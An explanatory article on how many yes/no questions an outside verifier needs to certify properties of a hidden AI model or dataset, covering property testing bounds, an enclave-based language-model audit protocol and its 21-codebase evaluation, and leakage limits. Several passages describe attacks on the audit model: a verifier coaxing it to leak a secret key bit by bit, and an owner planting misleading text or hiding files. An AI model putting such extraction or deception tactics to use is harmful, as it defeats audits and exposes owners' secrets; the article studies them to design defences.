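# How many yes/no questions an outside verifier needs to certify a property of a hidden AI system or dataset

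## What does it mean to test a hidden object with a limited number of questions?

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what an algorithm can establish about a very large object by inspecting only a small part of it. The standard textbook, Goldreich's *Introduction to Property Testing* (2017), describes the task as distinguishing objects that have some fixed property from objects that are "far" from having it. The field developed around programs, polynomials and graphs. Its results are also relevant to audits of AI systems, because an outside auditor can often ask some questions about a company's model or training data but not inspect all of it.

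Suppose a company holds a dataset of one million records and says that none contains personal medical data. A regulator or prospective buyer wants to check the claim, but the company will not hand over the dataset. The dataset is the hidden object, the company is its owner, and the verifier is the outside party that asks the questions and decides whether to accept the claim. The owner has an interest in the outcome and may lie.

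A verifier can ask only a limited number of questions, partly because enough answers add up to a copy of the data. Rowstron (2026) caps the number for this reason in *Agentic Witnessing*, a design for audits in which a language model answers the questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) raises a similar concern about hidden models, where the ideal query is informative about the audited property but reveals as little as possible about the model itself. Cost also limits the number of questions, since checking a single model output may require a human expert to label it (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*).

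### Properties, distance and testers

We can number the records from 1 to n, where n is 1,000,000, and let xᵢ = 1 if record i contains personal medical data and xᵢ = 0 if it does not, assuming for now that anyone who reads a record can tell. For this claim, the dataset is then a string x of one million bits. A property, in this theory, is the set of all strings that have it. The owner's claim corresponds to the set whose only member is the string of one million zeros.

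The relative Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the fraction of positions at which they differ:

δ(x, z) = |{i : xᵢ ≠ zᵢ}| / n.

The distance of x from a property is its distance from the nearest string that has the property. In the example, this is the share of medical records, because the owner would have to change those records. A string is ε-far from the property if its distance is at least ε. With ε = 0.01, a dataset is far from the owner's claim if it contains at least 10,000 medical records.

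A tester for a property is a randomised algorithm that knows n and ε, looks up entries of x, and meets two conditions:

1. If x has the property, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3.
2. If x is ε-far from the property, the algorithm rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own coin tosses, not from any assumption about which datasets are likely. The guarantee therefore covers every dataset, including one the owner designed to fool the tester, as long as the owner could not foresee the coin tosses. If a dataset lacks the property but is not ε-far from it, the tester may give either verdict. The figure of 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of repetitions (Goldreich, 2016, *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*).

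A simple tester for the medical claim picks 110 records at random and rejects if any of them is medical. A clean dataset always passes. If one record in a hundred is medical, the probability that all 110 picks miss is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 0.331, just under 1/3. A dataset of a billion records would also need only 110 picks.

This tester has one-sided error, so it never rejects an object that has the property. A tester with two-sided error can wrongly reject as well as wrongly accept. Suppose the owner had claimed instead that more than half of the records are in English. The natural test estimates the share of English records from a random selection, and an unlucky selection can make it reject a true claim. A tester with one-sided error would have to read at least half of the records before it could reject the claim, even if every record it read was in French, because the unread records could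 all be in English.

The query complexity of a property is the smallest number of look-ups that suffices to test it. It is never more than n, because an algorithm that reads the whole object counts as a tester. The main questions are how far below n it falls and how it depends on ε. Running time is secondary in most of this literature.

Testers also differ in when they choose their questions. A non-adaptive tester fixes its whole list in advance, as the one above does. An adaptive tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. For example, if record 4,812 looks like a hospital invoice, it might check records 4,811 and 4,813 next. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines a deterministic audit with a budget of N questions as N + 1 functions. Each of the first N functions takes the earlier questions and answers and returns the next question, and the last function turns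 all the questions and answers into an estimate. A non-adaptive tester can always replace an adaptive one by asking every question the adaptive tester might ask, but the number of questions grows exponentially. Ten adaptive questions with one-bit answers become about a thousand non-adaptive ones, and forty become about a trillion, at which point it would be less work to look at the whole dataset.

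### Why "far from true" instead of "false"

The owner claimed that the dataset contains no medical records at all, but the tester above does not check that. If the dataset contains exactly one, the tester finds it in about one of every nine thousand attempts.

Choosing the look-ups more cleverly does not help. Suppose a single medical record sits at a random position among the n records. Until the tester looks at that position, it receives the same answers it would get from a clean dataset, so it behaves the same way. With q look-ups, the record can therefore change the probability of rejection by at most q/n. But a tester that accepts the clean dataset with probability 2/3 and rejects the tainted one with probability 2/3 needs a change of at least 1/3, so it must examine at least a third of the million records. To rule out the medical record with certainty, it must examine all of them. Goldreich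 uses this argument, which also holds for adaptive algorithms, to show that deciding exactly whether a string has a majority of ones takes a number of look-ups proportional to its length.

A tester can manage with few questions if it only has to distinguish objects that have the property from objects that are far from having it. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application. It is clearly acceptable when nobody could examine the whole object anyway, or when a quick test is used to weed out bad cases before a full examination. It is also acceptable when the objects that occur in practice are either sound or very bad, or when an object close to having the property is nearly as useful as one that has it. For example, if the concern is that the company merged a hospital's files into its dataset, there will be either tens of thousands of medical records or none, and the test can tell these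 cases apart. But if the law treats even one patient's record as a breach, the test is not enough, because passing it supports only the weaker claim that fewer than one record in a hundred is medical.

For some properties, a tester can meet the definition without telling the verifier anything. One example is the claim that a dataset contains an even number of medical records. Deciding this exactly requires checking every record, since changing whether any one of them is medical changes the answer. But every dataset is at most one record away from satisfying the claim, so a tester may accept without looking at any records.

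The distance from the owner's claim also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose that the million records sit in 1,000 files of 1,000 records each, and that every file contains one medical record. The dataset is 0.1% away from the claim if we count records but 100% away if we count files, in which case opening any one file exposes the problem. Goldreich insists on fixing the representation of an object before discussing tests of it, because the representation determines both what one look-up returns and which objects count as far.

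A variant called tolerant testing also accepts datasets that nearly have the property. The verifier might decide that a few stray medical records are inevitable, and agree to accept any dataset with at most 0.1% medical records and reject any with 1% or more. The difference between the two rates, here 0.9 percentage points, is called the gap and usually written g. Tolerant testing can be harder than standard testing.

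### Reads, samples and whole-object questions

The look-ups so far were all of one kind. People use "querying" a dataset or a model to mean at least three different things, and the counts for each are not interchangeable.

A read returns one entry of the hidden object, at a position the verifier chooses. "What is in record 417,203?" and "Does record 417,203 contain personal medical data?" are both reads. Ron's survey *Property Testing* (2008) gives the general form as "what is f(x)?", where f is the hidden function and x is a point the tester chooses. For a graph, a read might ask whether an edge joins two given vertices. When the hidden object is a model, a read is its output on one input. In Yan and Zhang's setting, a regulator sends a company, such as a lender, the features of one case and receives the model's two-valued decision. In property testing, "Boolean query" normally means a read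 like this, whose answer is a single bit. The restriction to one entry matters more than the length of the answer.

A sample is an item drawn at random from a distribution that the verifier does not control. For example, a verifier without access to the stored dataset might see only some of the records as they arrive from users, so it could not ask for record 417,203 or its neighbours. This would hardly affect the 110-record tester, which picks at random anyway, provided that arrivals are typical of the whole dataset. It would be a serious problem for the adaptive search around a suspicious invoice, because that search depends on requesting particular records. The meaning of distance also changes, because an error now counts in proportion to how often it appears.

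Many situations in machine learning fall between reading and sampling. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a database of patients. Researchers can run an expensive diagnostic test on any patient in it, but they cannot ask whether the same patient would still be ill if he were ten years younger or had never smoked. In the paper's model, the tester draws a large pool of cheap unlabelled examples and then pays for labels on a few of them, so the number of examples and the number of labels are counted separately. Couteau and colleagues apply the same distinction to model audits, where the price of collecting an input can differ greatly from the price of having someone judge the model's response to it.

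The third kind is the whole-object question, a yes/no question whose answer may depend on every part of the hidden object. "Does any of the million records contain personal medical data?" has a one-bit answer, like the question about record 417,203, but a truthful answer settles the owner's claim completely, even if only one record contains such data. Rowstron calls questions of this type "simple Boolean queries". One example is whether a private codebase implements the system that its paper describes, which a language model answers after looking through the files. These queries are much more powerful than those in property testing, despite the similar name. Every yes/no read is also a whole-object question that ignores the rest of the object, but very few whole-object questions are reads. To answer the medical data question, somebody has to examine all million records, and the verifier has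 to trust that examiner.

### Where the model came from

Property testing favours reads because it was first used to check programs. Around 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld considered a user who has a program that may compute its intended function incorrectly, and who can run it on any input but does not want to analyse its code. Their best-known test checks for linearity. A function f from strings of bits to single bits is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, with addition modulo 2. The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks that equation. This takes three reads with one-bit answers, the fewest possible according to *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016).

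In *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996), Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then explained why such tests work. Linearity is a global property, but it is equivalent to many small conditions, one for each pair x and y. Such a characterisation is robust if any function far from having the property violates a substantial fraction of the conditions, so that checking a few at random is likely to find a violation. The medical claim is a trivial instance, with one condition per record. Balcan and colleagues credit Rubinfeld and Sudan with the standard model of testing.

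The general theory dates from *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998). The paper treated testing as a computational problem in its own right, allowed adaptive questions and two-sided error, and applied testing to graphs. For example, it showed how to test whether a graph is k-colourable, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with k colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. The number of edge reads this test needs depends on ε and not on the size of the graph.

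The objects being tested changed over time, and so did the standard of success. Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* describes this as a change in scale. A function computed by a short program has so many entries that a test is useful only if it reads a tiny number of them, whereas for a large dataset stored on a disk, reading any number well below its size is a saving. AI audits involve both kinds of object. The million records are a stored dataset. A language model, treated as a table of its outputs on all possible prompts, belongs with the functions, and even its owner could not read the whole table.

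### When the owner takes part

A tester works alone and relies on each read returning the true entry. In an audit, the owner is usually present and eager to help, for its own reasons. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, model this situation. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between an untrusted prover, here the owner, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier of limited means who follows the rules. Completeness requires that if the claim is true, an owner who follows the protocol convinces the verifier with high probability, say at least 2/3. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only a small probability, say at most 1/3, whatever strategy the owner adopts. If the verifier reads only a small part of the object, a single record that violates the property can defeat soundness,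 so the condition is weakened to cover only objects that are ε-far from the property. The result is an interactive proof of proximity, which Couteau and colleagues adapt to the evaluation of models.

The known theorems put limits on reads, on samples, and on how much work a verifier can avoid by talking to the owner. An audit by yes/no questions typically caps the number of questions about the whole object instead, and Rowstron suggests a cap of about forty. A verifier with forty such questions to ask about a million records has to find out which of these counts, if any, limits what the audit can certify.

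## What does a yes/no audit by a language model look like?

The cap of about forty questions comes from Agentic Witnessing, which Rowstron designed for claims that existing cryptography can't practically prove. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a precise mathematical statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, but there is no practical way to turn "this codebase implements the system described in the paper" into such a statement. A language model can judge that claim instead, and the owner's code stays private if the model answers only yes or no.

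Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, had already proposed using a capable model as a trusted third party. In their simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without disclosing what they own. The two agree on a model, a prompt, the input format, and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". The researchers concede that the guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, partly because ordinary language doesn't always determine what the model should compute. Agentic Witnessing also restricts the outputs, but it lets the verifier make up questions during the audit.

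### The protocol

The audit involves three programs. The verifier's program uses a language model to plan questions. The owner's program stores the files and provides them on request. The third program, the answerer, inspects the files and answers the verifier's questions. It runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The answerer's source code is public, so the verifier and the owner can both check what it does. They have to trust that code and the maker of the chip, but they don't have to trust each other.

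The owner starts the audit by signing a ticket that contains a random session number, the time, the owner's public key and two limits, which the answerer enforces. In Rowstron's example, the verifier may ask at most 40 questions, and the answerer may make at most 50 tool calls to the owner's program per question. The enclave hardware then signs a statement that ties the ticket to a fingerprint of the answerer's code, so neither side can swap in different code later.

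Next, the owner commits to its files by computing a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and sending the signed list of hashes to the answerer. Whenever the answerer receives a file, it recomputes the hash and aborts the audit if the two don't match. This prevents the owner from rewriting a file after seeing some of the questions. However, the hashes don't show that these are the right files, because an owner could commit to a clean copy of its code and run something else in production.

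The verifier starts with a property, such as whether the code implements a certain paper, and breaks it into narrower questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. To find an answer, the answerer can list the files in a folder, read a file, or search the whole collection. The owner runs the search index, so a dishonest owner could leave files out of the results. The answerer would notice only if it later opened a file that an earlier search should have returned.

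The verifier receives one of four words, with no explanation: true, false, unsure or error. A few lines of ordinary code block any other output, so even if the verifier tricks the model into writing out a secret, the text cannot leave the enclave.

The owner and the answerer also keep a joint record of the tool calls. Its starting value, H₀, is a hash of the file list and the ticket, and each further step is

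Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ),

where qᵢ is the i-th tool call and aᵢ is its result. Altering any step would change every later value, so the latest value serves as a fingerprint of the whole exchange. After each question the owner signs this value together with the answer. The answerer then gives the verifier a public attestation, which is a signature covering the question and the owner's signature. When the session ends, the answerer also produces a private proof containing the full log and its reasoning. Only the owner can decrypt this, and might do so in court to show how the answerer reached its conclusions. An owner can still plant text in its files to mislead the model, but it has to do this before the audit starts, and the signed record preserves the evidence.

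Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. The checks confirmed, for example, that an attacker cannot extract the files from the messages and that the owner cannot disown the record after signing it. They cover only the messages and signatures, not whether the language model answers correctly, and a wrong answer would get the same signatures as a right one.

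### The audit of 21 codebases

Rowstron first ran the system on its own code. Simple checks, such as whether any Python file imports the library Flask, took one question each, while broader ones took between five and ten. At one point the draft paper described the caps on questions and tool calls, which nobody had programmed yet, and the audit correctly reported that they were missing.

The main test used 21 published computer science papers whose code is on GitHub. The system treated the code as private and judged five properties of each codebase. Each audit took 23 to 54 questions (38 on average) and 204 to 1,046 tool calls (about 16 per question). Audits lasted 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so the suggested cap would have cut them short in a single session.

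| Property | Verdicts with the right paper | Changed with a wrong paper | Disputed by the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. The code implements the paper | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 20 | 0 |
| Q2. There is good evidence that the paper's results come from the code | 19 yes, 2 no | 19 | 0 |
| Q3. The code seems complete, would compile, and shows signs of testing | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 | 5 |
| Q4. The code is of production quality or prototype quality | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 | 2 |
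| Q5. All cryptographic components are correct | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 | 4 |

Published code should pass Q1 and Q2, and all but five verdicts were as expected. Rowstron looked into the five exceptions and found them plausible. For example, the paper on FwdLLM, a system for training language models on phones, describes an Android version, but the repository contains no mobile code. For Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models efficiently, the audit found no experiment scripts, but according to the paper they are in a different branch of the repository. That verdict was correct for the files the answerer received but may be wrong about the research.

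As a control, Rowstron repeated all 21 audits but gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper each time. Every verdict on Q1 and Q2 was "no". This is good evidence that the system doesn't approve everything, although telling a database from a video-streaming system is much easier than noticing that one component is missing.

Q3 to Q5 do not mention the paper, so the control should not have changed their verdicts. Yet 18 of the 63 verdicts (29%) changed, across 15 of the 21 codebases. Rowstron reports that less than 20% of answers changed, which fits a count over all 105 answers (18 of 105 is 17%). But the answers to Q1 and Q2 were supposed to depend on the paper, so they can't be used to measure how stable the system is.

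Rowstron suggests that the changed verdicts were borderline cases. This is plausible for Q4, since a codebase may well fall between a prototype and a product. It is less plausible for Q5, because five of its eight changes were complete reversals between "yes" and "no", and some of those concerned code that may contain no cryptography.

That last detail comes from a third experiment, in which Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, full access to the same codebases. Gemini CLI disagreed with the original audit on 11 of the 105 answers, all of them in Q3 to Q5. In three of the 11 cases it reached the same one-word verdict and disagreed only with the reasons. For StreamBox, a system for running short machine-learning jobs on graphics processors, it found that the source files were empty skeletons. The first audit had judged this code complete and its cryptography faulty, and the second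 had reached the opposite verdict on both points.

Findings that both runs agreed on could also be wrong. Both runs faulted the cryptography in bpftime, a tool for extending programs while they run, but Gemini CLI found only correct use of a standard library. The first audit's summary also named the wrong main programming language. A verifier that sees only one-word answers has to guess such details. One of its summaries refers to build files "(e.g., package.json, setup.py, or similar)" because the answers had established that there was a build file but not which one.

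The 94 agreements are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemini CLI was supposed to reach its own verdicts first, but it could see the earlier ones. It also used a model from the same family as the first system's, so the two may make the same mistakes. A person had to give it hints when it reached its text limit. Rowstron believes the results are mostly correct but did not check every statement by hand.

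Rowstron tested the system's privacy protections less thoroughly. The computer had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron emulated one and its attestations. The answerer also used a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the contents of the files went to Google. The design allows a small open model to run inside the enclave instead, but Rowstron chose the remote one for its better judgement and expects providers to offer large models in enclaves soon.

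### Why the owner caps the questions

The protocol lets the verifier ask questions unrelated to the property under audit. If the codebase contains a 256-bit secret key, the verifier could ask whether each bit in turn is 1 and learn the whole key after 256 questions, even though each answer would be a harmless-looking "true" or "false".

The cap limits this. With four possible answers to each of 40 questions, there are at most 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences of answers. In bits, this is

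40 × log₂ 4 = 80.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't raise the limit, because those answers already determine the next question. If the answerer only says "true" or "false", the limit falls to 40 bits. To get all 80 bits, the verifier would have to use all four words as a code, for example by asking the answerer to say "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" when the next two bits of the key are 00, 01, 10 or 11, respectively.

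Rowstron states the limit in terms of mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another on average. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that this measure can be misleading about how easily a secret can be guessed. For example, the secret might be a random 80-bit number. One system reveals only the first 11 bits. Another reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The mutual information is about 11 bits for the first system and 10 for the second, so the second looks slightly safer. But an attacker who sees the second system's output can guess the full secret with probability at least 1/8, compared with 1 in 2⁶⁹ for the first.

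They propose a stricter measure, maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can improve an attacker's chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. The second system leaks about 77 bits by this measure. Rowstron's bound also holds under this measure, because maximal leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is 80 bits here. One session therefore multiplies the chance of guessing any secret by at most 2⁸⁰. For a random 256-bit key, the chance rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2¹⁷⁶, which is still negligible, and the weights of a large model are even harder to guess.

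This protection does not extend to smaller secrets. Thirty yes/no questions are enough to find a nine-digit identity number, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. One question is enough to find out whether a particular patient is in the dataset, or whether a company uses a particular training method. The bound limits the number of bits revealed, whatever they are about. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) uses a framework that addresses this with a gain function, which describes what the attacker wants and how much each guess is worth to them. An owner could use a gain function to compare the harm from two questions with the same number of possible answers, but only if it knows what the verifier wants to learn.

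Soares and colleagues also distinguish the leakage averaged over all runs of a system from the leakage in the run that actually happened. Suppose a verifier asks whether a certain person in the dataset has a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The answer is nearly always "no", so the question yields only about 0.01 bits on average. But if the answer is "yes", the probability that this person has the disease rises from one in a thousand to certainty for the verifier. An owner deciding mid-session whether to allow another question would care about what the verifier has learned so far, which a count of questions does not measure.

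The bound also applies to only one session at a time. Four sessions allow up to 320 bits, enough for the 256-bit key, and a verifier limited to "true" and "false" would need seven. Several verifiers could also pool their answers. The answerer can't prevent this because it keeps no memory between sessions, so that an attack in one audit can't affect the next. The owner therefore has to keep a running total and stop signing tickets when it gets too high. Some of the reported audits would have exceeded the limit, including the longest, whose 54 questions allow up to 108 bits.

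Response time also leaks information, and the calculation doesn't account for this. In the self-audit, even the simple questions took between 16 seconds and two minutes, depending partly on how many files the answerer had to look at. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

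Despite these gaps, the limit is far stronger than anything available for free-text answers. A model that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey more than 80 bits in five tokens. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) allow free-text answers and note that an enclave alone is not enough, since the model can still reveal sensitive inputs in its answers. They train the model to resist requests for such inputs and add a monitor that rephrases suspicious answers. They report negligible leakage in tests, including against attackers who adapt to the defences, but these tests do not establish a limit that holds whatever the model does.

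### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor in a box* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another way to protect the owner. It also puts a language model in an enclave, but the two sides agree on the questions beforehand, in a plan that fixes the inputs, code, prompts and output format. Nothing runs until both have signed the plan. The output can be as small as a single bit. As in Agentic Witnessing, ordinary code enforces the restriction, so it holds even if the model misbehaves.

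The signed plan addresses a weakness that the 80-bit limit leaves. The owner reads each question in advance and can refuse one about a named patient while accepting one about medical records in general. But the verifier can't follow up on a surprising answer unless the plan allows it. Rowstron mentions a compromise in which the owner approves each question during the session.

The number of bits still depends on what the plan releases. In the post's worked example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and an AI company may ask only one question, which is what share of the conversations is about work. The company receives only total counts, but 1,000 conversations allow 1,001 possible results, so this one question can convey almost 10 bits.

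If the model flags a violation, the design also gives the accused party a limited time to appeal by showing that the flag was a mistake. The party can correct a small error in the data, such as a typo that set off the flag, and have the check run again. Or it can propose a second question, for example to show that an apparent reference to a public figure is really the name of an internal product. The owner of bpftime could have used such a process to contest the verdict on its cryptography. Agentic Witnessing would give the owner an encrypted log of the model's reasoning but no set procedure for using it.

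Appeals correct only one kind of error, since no owner will contest a mistaken verdict in its favor. The post therefore proposes making the model quick to flag problems and letting appeals remove the false alarms. Appeals also release more information. Each one produces another result, and when one succeeds, the model writes a summary of a few words for a public log, which can contain much more than one bit. The log also records failed appeals, so others can see when a party keeps trying small changes until one gets through.

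The post also considers an owner who presents clean files but uses others. It distinguishes a positive commitment, proof that the claimed process is running, from a negative commitment, proof that nothing else is going on. A yes/no check inside an enclave can supply only a positive commitment. For a negative one, the post suggests that an independent evaluator should first get broad access to the company's data and part of its code, decide which questions matter, and set up automatic checks that release perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator would then return periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the systems in use and look for new questions.

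The post includes a working prototype that runs an open model in a real enclave, which Agentic Witnessing did not have. But it is only a demonstration. Anyone can log in as both parties and see both sides' data, and no one has seriously tried to break it. Under this arrangement, the weekly bits would take more than a year and a half to reach the 80 bits that Rowstron allows in one session, but the evaluator would already have seen much of what the owner wanted to keep hidden.

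## How many reads does a verifier need when nobody helps?

A verifier without an enclave or a cooperative owner has to read the hidden object one entry at a time. Suppose each read returns the true entry. If 1% of the records are medical, a tester that reads 110 at random finds one with probability 2/3. No verifier, however clever, can match that with ten reads, and the reason applies to almost every property.

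### Why the cost is at least of order 1/ε

The argument that made a single medical record so costly to find also gives this bound. This time, spoil a clean dataset by putting medical records at a random fraction ε of the positions. The verifier can't tell the spoiled dataset from the clean one until it reads one of those positions, and q reads hit one with probability at most qε. Its probability of accepting therefore differs between the two datasets by at most qε. A tester needs a difference of at least 1/3, so

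qε ≥ 1/3, or q ≥ 1/(3ε).

For ε = 0.01, this means at least 34 reads.

The exact minimum for the medical claim is 69 reads. A verifier should reject if it finds a medical record and otherwise accept with some fixed probability p. After q reads, it accepts the clean dataset with probability p, which must be at least 2/3, and the spoiled one with probability p × 0.99^q, which must be at most 1/3. With p = 2/3, the smallest q that works is 69. The 110-record tester needs more reads because it never rejects a clean dataset, while the 69-record tester rejects a clean dataset a third of the time.

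*A basic lower bound for property testing* (Fischer, 2024) extended the argument to any property that some objects have and others are far from having. If U is an object far from the property and V is the compliant object nearest to it, they differ at some set D of positions. Copying U's entries into V at l of these positions gives an object exactly l changes away from the property. It can't be further, because undoing the changes restores V, or nearer, because then some compliant object would be closer to U than V is. If the l positions are chosen at random from D, each read hits one of them with probability at most l/|D|, so a tester needs at least |D|/(3l) reads. When U is at distance α from the property and l = εn, this comes to α/(3ε).

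Researchers had long assumed this bound held, but Fischer knew of no published proof of the general case. In *On properties that are non-trivial to test*, Bshouty and Goldreich (2024) prove it for properties that contain only a tiny fraction of all strings. Some condition is necessary, because the bound fails for claims such as "the number of medical records is even", which every dataset nearly satisfies.

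### Yao's principle and adaptive questions

The calculation above assumes the verifier's reads are fixed in advance. A real verifier may use randomness and may choose each read based on earlier answers, so the proof has to handle both.

Yao's minimax principle lets us prove limits on randomised testers by studying only deterministic ones. Fixing a randomised tester's coin tosses in advance makes it deterministic, so a randomised tester is a random choice among deterministic algorithms. Suppose we choose one distribution over compliant objects and another over far objects, and show that for every deterministic algorithm with q reads, the probability of accepting a compliant object exceeds the probability of accepting a far one by less than 1/3. An average over deterministic algorithms can't do better than the best of them, so no randomised tester with q reads works either. One pair of distributions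 therefore rules out all these testers, and we don't have to find a bad dataset for each one.

*Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (Palit and Yoshida, 2026) states a slightly more flexible version. The second distribution may produce, with some small probability η, an object that isn't far from the property, as long as the difference stays below 1/3 − η.

Adaptivity doesn't help with the medical claim either. A deterministic verifier always reads the same position first, and each later choice depends only on the answers so far. As long as every answer is "clean", it therefore follows a fixed list, and a random 1% of positions includes at least one of the list's q entries with probability at most qε. The verifier can depart from the list only after it finds a medical record, which already disproves the claim. Fischer's proof uses the same idea without Yao's principle, by running the adaptive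 tester on V's answers instead of the real ones.

For other properties, adaptivity can save reads. *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (2025) describes a pattern in strings for which non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need order log(1/ε)/ε reads, while an adaptive one needs only order 1/ε. But according to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), adaptivity and two-sided error don't often make testers more efficient.

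### What forty clean checks establish

If q random reads find no violation, the verifier can rule out a violation rate r at 95% confidence when

(1 − r)^q ≤ 0.05.

For q = 40, this gives r = 7.2%. If Rowstron's cap of forty applied to reads, a verifier that found nothing could conclude only that the dataset contains fewer than about 72,000 medical records. An owner with 10,000 such records would pass two times out of three, and one with 1,000 would pass 96% of the time.

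| Rate or margin | Clean reads needed to rule out this violation rate | Reads needed to estimate a share near 50% to within this margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 97 |
| 5% | 59 | 385 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,604 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 960,400 |

Both columns are for 95% confidence and an object much larger than the number of reads. A tenfold lower rate requires ten times as many reads (middle column), and a tenfold smaller margin requires a hundred times as many (right-hand column).

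Estimation takes more reads because no single read settles the claim. Suppose the claim is that more than half of the records are in English, and the verifier must reject it if the share is 49% or less. One French record is consistent with the claim, so the verifier has to count. In q reads, a gap of g between the two shares changes the expected count by gq, while chance moves the count by about √q/2. The verifier can detect the difference only when gq is at least comparable to √q, so q must be of order 1/g². With a gap of one percentage point, a tester needs about 1,850 reads to be right two times out of three. Fischer's general bound gives only 17 for this claim, so it can be far below the number of reads needed.

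Tolerant testing doesn't always need this many reads. The 110-record test separates a 0.1% rate of medical records from a 1% rate, because a dataset at the lower rate passes it almost 90% of the time. But separating 0.9% from 1% takes about 7,000 reads.

### The same ε at very different costs

The number of reads also depends on the property. A verifier can use few reads to check some claims that are much more complicated than "no record is medical". Suppose a model takes n yes/no inputs and returns one bit, so its full table of outputs has 2ⁿ entries. The model is linear exactly when its output is a parity, which depends only on whether some fixed subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones, as in a simple checksum.

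*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that if a function passes the three-read test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. A function that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs therefore fails each run with probability at least 1%, so 110 independent runs catch it with probability at least 2/3. This takes 330 reads, whether the model has 20 input bits or 2,000.

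Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, use voting to explain why such a local check works. For any input p, each other input x predicts that f(p) equals f(p + x) − f(x). Let g(p) be the majority prediction. If the test rarely fails, most predictions match f, so f and g agree on nearly all inputs. One can then show that g is exactly linear.

Suppose the owner claims that the model is a parity of exactly k inputs. *Property Testing Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity* (Blais, Brody and Matulef, 2012) proves that testing this claim takes on the order of k reads when k is at most n/2. The proof turns any tester into a way for two people to solve a problem known to require a lot of communication.

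Alice has a set A of input variables and Bob has a set B. The sizes of the sets add up to k + 2, and the sets share at most one element. Alice and Bob want to know whether the sets share an element. Earlier work had shown that they must exchange on the order of k bits to find out, even if they share random coins and accept a small chance of error. Alice forms the parity of the variables in A, and Bob forms the parity of those in B. The sum of these two functions, h, is the parity of the variables that belong to exactly one set, because a shared variable cancels out. For k = 4, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} give the parity of variables 1, 2, 4 and 5. If Bob has {4, 5, 6} instead, h is a parity of six variables. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so in the second case h is very far from any parity of four variables.

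Alice and Bob can therefore answer their question by running the tester on h. Neither of them knows h, but whenever the tester reads h(x), Alice sends her value at x and Bob sends his, so each read takes two bits of communication. If the tester used far fewer than k reads, Alice and Bob would solve the problem with fewer bits than it requires.

The same proof covers the claim that a model's output depends on at most k of its inputs, which is more likely to come up in an audit. A lender might say that its model ignores all but ten of the features it receives. The method also gives the 1/g² lower bound on reads for estimation. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to decide whether the number of positions where the strings differ is above or below n/2, given that it is at least gn away from n/2. They must exchange order 1/g² bits, except at the smallest margins. If they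 could estimate the share of ones in the string that marks where theirs differ with fewer reads, they could decide by exchanging fewer bits.

The number of reads can be the sum of a term in k and a term in ε, rather than their product. *Classes Testable with O(1/ϵ) Queries for ϵ Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) cites a tester for parities of at most k inputs that uses order k log k + 1/ε reads, and gives one for functions of at most k inputs that uses order k2ᵏ + 1/ε. Once ε is small enough, 1/ε is the larger term, and the complexity of the claim hardly affects the number of reads.

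### When the cost grows with the object

Suppose the owner claims that no record appears twice, but the dataset consists of 500,000 different records, each stored twice in random places. This dataset is 50% away from the claim. At that distance, two reads would be enough for the medical claim, but this claim requires the verifier to find two matching records. With q reads it sees q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability of about one in a million. Until the verifier finds a match, the dataset looks like one without duplicates, so by the argument used for the medical claim, the verifier needs more than 800 reads. That number grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

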